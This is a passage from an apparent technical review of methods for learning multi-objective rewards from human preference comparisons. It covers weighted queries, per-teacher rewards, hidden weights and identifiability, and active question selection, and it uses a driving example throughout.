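$$P(\tau \succ \tau' \mid \mathbf{w}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{x}).$$

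Repeated answers under one set of weights determine one weighted sum of the rows of $\mathbf{M}$. With $d$ independent sets of weights, the learner can solve for every row. A rotated matrix no longer fits the answers, because the expert's weights apply to named objectives. For example, if two trips truly differ by (3, 0, 0) and all the weight is on speed, the expert has a 95% chance of choosing the first trip. The half-turned matrix gives the difference as (−1, 2, 2), so it predicts a 27% chance.

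Putting all the weight on one objective is the same as asking the expert to compare policies on that objective alone. Mu and colleagues prove that error-free answers to these questions are enough to find the whole Pareto front, including parts that weighted sums miss. The answers show which policy is better on each objective, so they show directly whether one policy dominates another.

The experiments used a program with access to the true rewards as the expert. In each round of questioning, it labelled 300 pairs under each of 10 sets of weights, which would take a person more than three hours at four seconds a label. The five tasks included managing an energy store and driving on a three-lane highway. The driving task had separate rewards for speed, keeping to the rightmost lane and avoiding collisions.

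In most of the tests, the learner did about as well as an agent trained on the true rewards, and in the highway test it did better. Mu and colleagues say the comparisons kept the agent from pursuing speed too aggressively. But the simulated expert computed its answers from the true rewards, so the answers could not contain more information about the objectives than those rewards did. The highway result is probably due to the learned rewards being easier for the agent to optimise. On a task with rare rewards, the Pareto front found with the learned rewards covered less than the one found with the true rewards.

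People may find the question hard to answer. Drago and colleagues object that the expert must put a number on each objective before applying the weights, which comparisons were meant to avoid. "Speed counts 0.7" is not well defined until the expert knows how much speed equals one unit of safety. If the passenger treats 20 extra seconds of tailgating as a loss of 6 units instead of 2, the weighted sum for the pair in the table falls from 0.8 to −0.4, which reverses the answer.

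An expert may also follow the stated weights only partly. Suppose they use weights halfway between equal weights and the stated ones, so that a stated 0.9 for speed becomes 0.7. The learner then fits every answer perfectly with a reward matrix whose conflict component is half its true size. The MOBT learner makes the same error when it assumes twice the true $\gamma$. If the expert always weighted the objectives equally, the learned objectives would be identical.

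### Teachers and groups in place of objectives

Another approach is to learn a separate reward from each person. In *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), teacher $j$ judges clips by a weighted sum $\boldsymbol{\omega}_j^\top\mathbf{r}$ of hidden rewards, so one teacher can care about several objectives at once. Drago and colleagues nevertheless classify *LEMUR* among methods with one teacher per objective. The learner fits one model to each teacher's answers and trains a range of policies that make different trade-offs between the teachers. With two teachers and three hidden rewards, it learns a vector of two rewards, one per teacher.

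In the main version, Adikari and colleagues also vary the weights slightly around the teacher's own from question to question, because one label constrains only one weighted sum of the hidden rewards. The learner knows the weights, so a human teacher would again have to answer according to stated numbers. A simpler version without these weights still learned effective compromise policies.

Training one reward on both teachers' pooled answers led to almost no progress on the four main tasks. *LEMUR* came closest to an agent trained on the teachers' true utilities. On a simulated hopping robot, its policies covered about 60% more of the space of possible outcomes than those from Mu and colleagues' method, which fitted one model to both teachers' answers. On the other three tasks, the difference was within the variation between runs. On a simulated running robot, 260 answers per teacher were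 enough to learn adequate policies.

Adikari and colleagues also ran a small human trial in which they acted as the teachers. One teacher preferred fast movement and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each gave 200 answers in under 30 minutes, and the resulting policies included a compromise between the two styles. The trial shows that the method can run on human answers, though these teachers knew the task and had clear instructions about what to prefer.

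Learning from teachers largely avoids the problem of negative weights. Each teacher's reward combines the true objectives with non-negative weights, so any positive mixture of the teachers' rewards does too. If every objective matters to at least one teacher and the learner has recovered the teachers' rewards correctly, the best policy for such a mixture is Pareto-optimal.

But the planner cannot reach weights outside the range the teachers span. If one teacher gives speed a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.5, the planner can find the policies that score (9, 2) and (6, 6) on speed and safety, but never the one that scores (2, 9).

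Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2025) treat each group of annotators as an objective and learn a set of Pareto-optimal policies, as Drago and colleagues describe. The annotators give only ordinary preferences. If the learner knows who belongs to which group, Bradley–Terry answers identify a single reward for each group. Each reward may mix speed and safety, like the two weightings in the committee from the second section.

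This approach can miss conflict within one person. If every passenger is torn between speed and safety but picks safety when forced to choose, all the groups appear to agree.

### When the expert keeps the weights hidden

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, ask only which of two trajectories is better. They assume that the expert combines the objectives with weights the learner does not know, and state that the number of answers needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is of order

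$$\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of failure. If a plain preference could reveal several objectives at this price, there would be little reason to collect any other label.

If the expert always uses the same weights, the answers cannot identify $\mathbf{M}$. In the driving example, the expert picks the first trip with probability $\sigma(\eta\,\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{M}\mathbf{x})$, where $\eta$ sets how consistent the expert is. The answers depend on $\mathbf{M}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ only through the $k$ numbers in $\eta\,\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{M}$, which form a single reward. With equal weights and $\eta = 1$, this reward is 0.5 for each kilometre, −0.05 for each second of tailgating and −0.75 for each hard braking. A matrix with these three numbers in both rows would give the same answer probabilities as the true one, even though its two objectives never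 conflict.

The bound is possible because only the weights have to be estimated. The algorithm takes the vector reward as an input, and the proof uses logistic regression on differences between vector returns that the learner already knows. In a simulated thermostat task, the true weights on energy and comfort were 0.3 and 0.7, and the method recovered 0.232 and 0.768 on average. In a comparison with ordinary logistic regression, the average errors in the weights were nearly the same, at 0.136 and 0.139.

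The proof also doesn't establish the stated rate. It bounds the error in the loss by a multiple of $\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)/N}$, and then bounds the error in the weights by the square root of that. Getting the weights to within $\varepsilon$ therefore requires getting the loss to within about $\varepsilon^2$, and the number of answers needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is a hundred times the stated number, apart from constants. Standard theory for logistic regression gives $1/\varepsilon^2$ when the returns are known and varied enough, so the claimed rate is plausible for the weights, but it needs a different proof.

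Plain preferences can reveal more if the hidden weights change from one answer to the next. For example, an expert who judges trips by speed 60% of the time and by safety otherwise chooses the faster trip about 60% of the time, whether the differences in speed and safety are (10, −10) or (20, −20). An expert with a single reward who chose the faster trip 60% of the time at the first difference would choose it 69% of the time at the second.

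As the differences grow, the switching expert's chance of choosing the first trip approaches 0%, 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on which objectives it wins. At the boundaries between these regions, the trips tie on one objective, so the boundaries show the direction of each row of $\mathbf{M}$. How quickly the probability changes near a boundary gives the row's length. With enough varied pairs, the learner could recover both objectives from plain preferences. But this works only if the expert switches between criteria, and it needs many answers to pairs with large conflicts.

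### When only the weights are unknown

If the reward vector is known, finding one user's weights takes few questions. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) asks the user to compare policies instead of single trajectories. Comparing single trajectories would not show whether the user prefers a policy that is always mediocre to one that is sometimes good and sometimes bad. Each policy is presented as a short list of trajectories with their probabilities. For example, a drive to the airport might take 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour.

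The method looks for policies whose values differ enough, then uses comparisons to estimate the ratios of their worth to the user. Suppose the user's hidden weights are 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety. A policy with values (9, 2) is worth 6.9 to them, and one with values (2, 9) is worth 4.1. The learner could ask the user to choose between the second policy and a gamble that gives the first with probability $p$ and otherwise cancels the trip, which is worth zero. The user is indifferent when $p = 4.1/6.9$, or 0.59. Seven questions, each halving the remaining range of $p$, are enough to find the weight on speed to within 0.01.

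In general, the number of questions grows slightly faster than the number of objectives, and in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This is much slower than the $1/\varepsilon^2$ growth usual with noisy answers, because the user never makes random mistakes. They answer "indistinguishable" when the two policies' values are within $\varepsilon$ of each other and otherwise always name the better policy.

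In the model of Shao and colleagues, that third answer means poor discernment, not conflict. A user who is sure only that speed deserves a weight between 0.3 and 0.7 cannot rank the gamble against the second policy for any $p$ above 0.59. A learner using the model would have to interpret these refusals as poor discernment, and would look for a single set of weights that this user does not have.

*The Minimax Complexity of Preference-Based Decision Making in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how many pairwise preferences a learner needs to choose a good policy for an unknown utility over the reward vector, without aiming to recover the rewards. Under assumptions about smoothness and noise, it gives matching upper and lower bounds that depend on the number of objectives and the shape of the Pareto front. A learner can therefore serve a single user well without knowing every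 reward. But one good policy is not enough for someone who wants a range of policies for different users or wants to know what each objective is.

### Combining the questions

A few separate questions can resolve much of the ambiguity that four-way answers leave. They add little work for the engineer, because in Drago and colleagues' setting the engineer has already told the expert what the objectives are.

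With two objectives, the worst gap is the unknown conflict sensitivity $\gamma$. Suppose the first trip is 1 km longer and has two more hard brakings, which gives a true difference of (0, −2). A learner that uses twice the true $\gamma$ estimates (−0.5, −1.5). When asked which trip is faster, the expert picks the first 50% of the time, but this learner predicts 38%. To match the expert's answers, the learner has to double its conflict component, which gives the correct scale. About 100 answers would favour the correct scale over the wrong one by 20 to 1. If the first trip were 5 km longer and had ten more hard brakings, five answers would be enough.

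An even split is useful because it means the pair is tied on speed, however reliably the expert judges speed. To use a pair with a clear winner, the learner would have to assume that the expert is as consistent when asked about speed as when asked for an overall preference.

With three objectives and a known $\gamma$, the same approach determines the rotation. A pair that truly differs by (0, 2, −2) ties on speed, but a matrix rotated by 10 degrees predicts a 60–40 split on the speed question, or 40–60 if the rotation is the other way. About 25 answers to this one question give the angle with a standard error of 10 degrees. If the difference is (0, 4, −4), about six answers give the same standard error.

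This pair cannot rule out a half-turn, which also predicts a tie on speed. About three answers on a pair that differs by (3, 0, 0) usually rule it out. The only confusion still possible is between safety and comfort, and a few answers about which trip is safer resolve it. The learner doesn't know in advance which pairs tie on speed, so it would need extra questions to find such a pair.

Another option is to ask the expert which objective the first trip wins on, but only after the expert answers "incomparable". With two objectives, this gives the same information as asking about both separately. If half the pairs are incomparable, it takes 1.5 questions per pair on average instead of 2. The follow-up can also reveal that the expert was unsure. An expert who called two trips incomparable because the footage was dark probably can't say which trip wins on which objective, and the learner can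 leave that answer out of its estimate of conflict between the objectives.

None of these additions shows how much safety the expert would give up for speed. To find out, the learner could ask which trip the expert would take if they had to choose. An expert with stable weights will answer consistently when asked again, but if an expert without them keeps changing their answer, the learner should not treat the average as an exchange rate between safety and speed.

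### Choosing informative pairs

A learner can also save the expert's time by choosing which pairs to show. One method is to keep several reward matrices that fit the answers so far and show a pair for which they predict different answers. For example, if hard braking affects speed in one matrix but not in another, the learner can show two trips that differ in braking and distance.

No choice of pairs can distinguish between the rotated MOBT matrices, so the learner has to ask a different question. For a pair whose true difference is (3, 0, 0), an answer to "which is faster?" multiplies the odds of the true matrix over the one rotated by a half turn by a geometric mean of about 2.9. The learner should therefore choose the question and the pair together, and consider how long the expert needs for each.

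The gains from choosing pairs may be modest in practice. When Adikari and colleagues selected the pairs whose answers the model was least sure of, performance improved only slightly over random selection, and clip length mattered more. Their random pairs came from an exploration phase designed to produce varied behaviour, so active selection may have had less to add.

Pairs where a model's predictions are uncertain may also be hard for the expert, who could then answer "incomparable" more often for reasons other than conflict. The guarantees of Drago and colleagues require independently drawn pairs, so they do not cover a learner that uses earlier answers to choose the next question.
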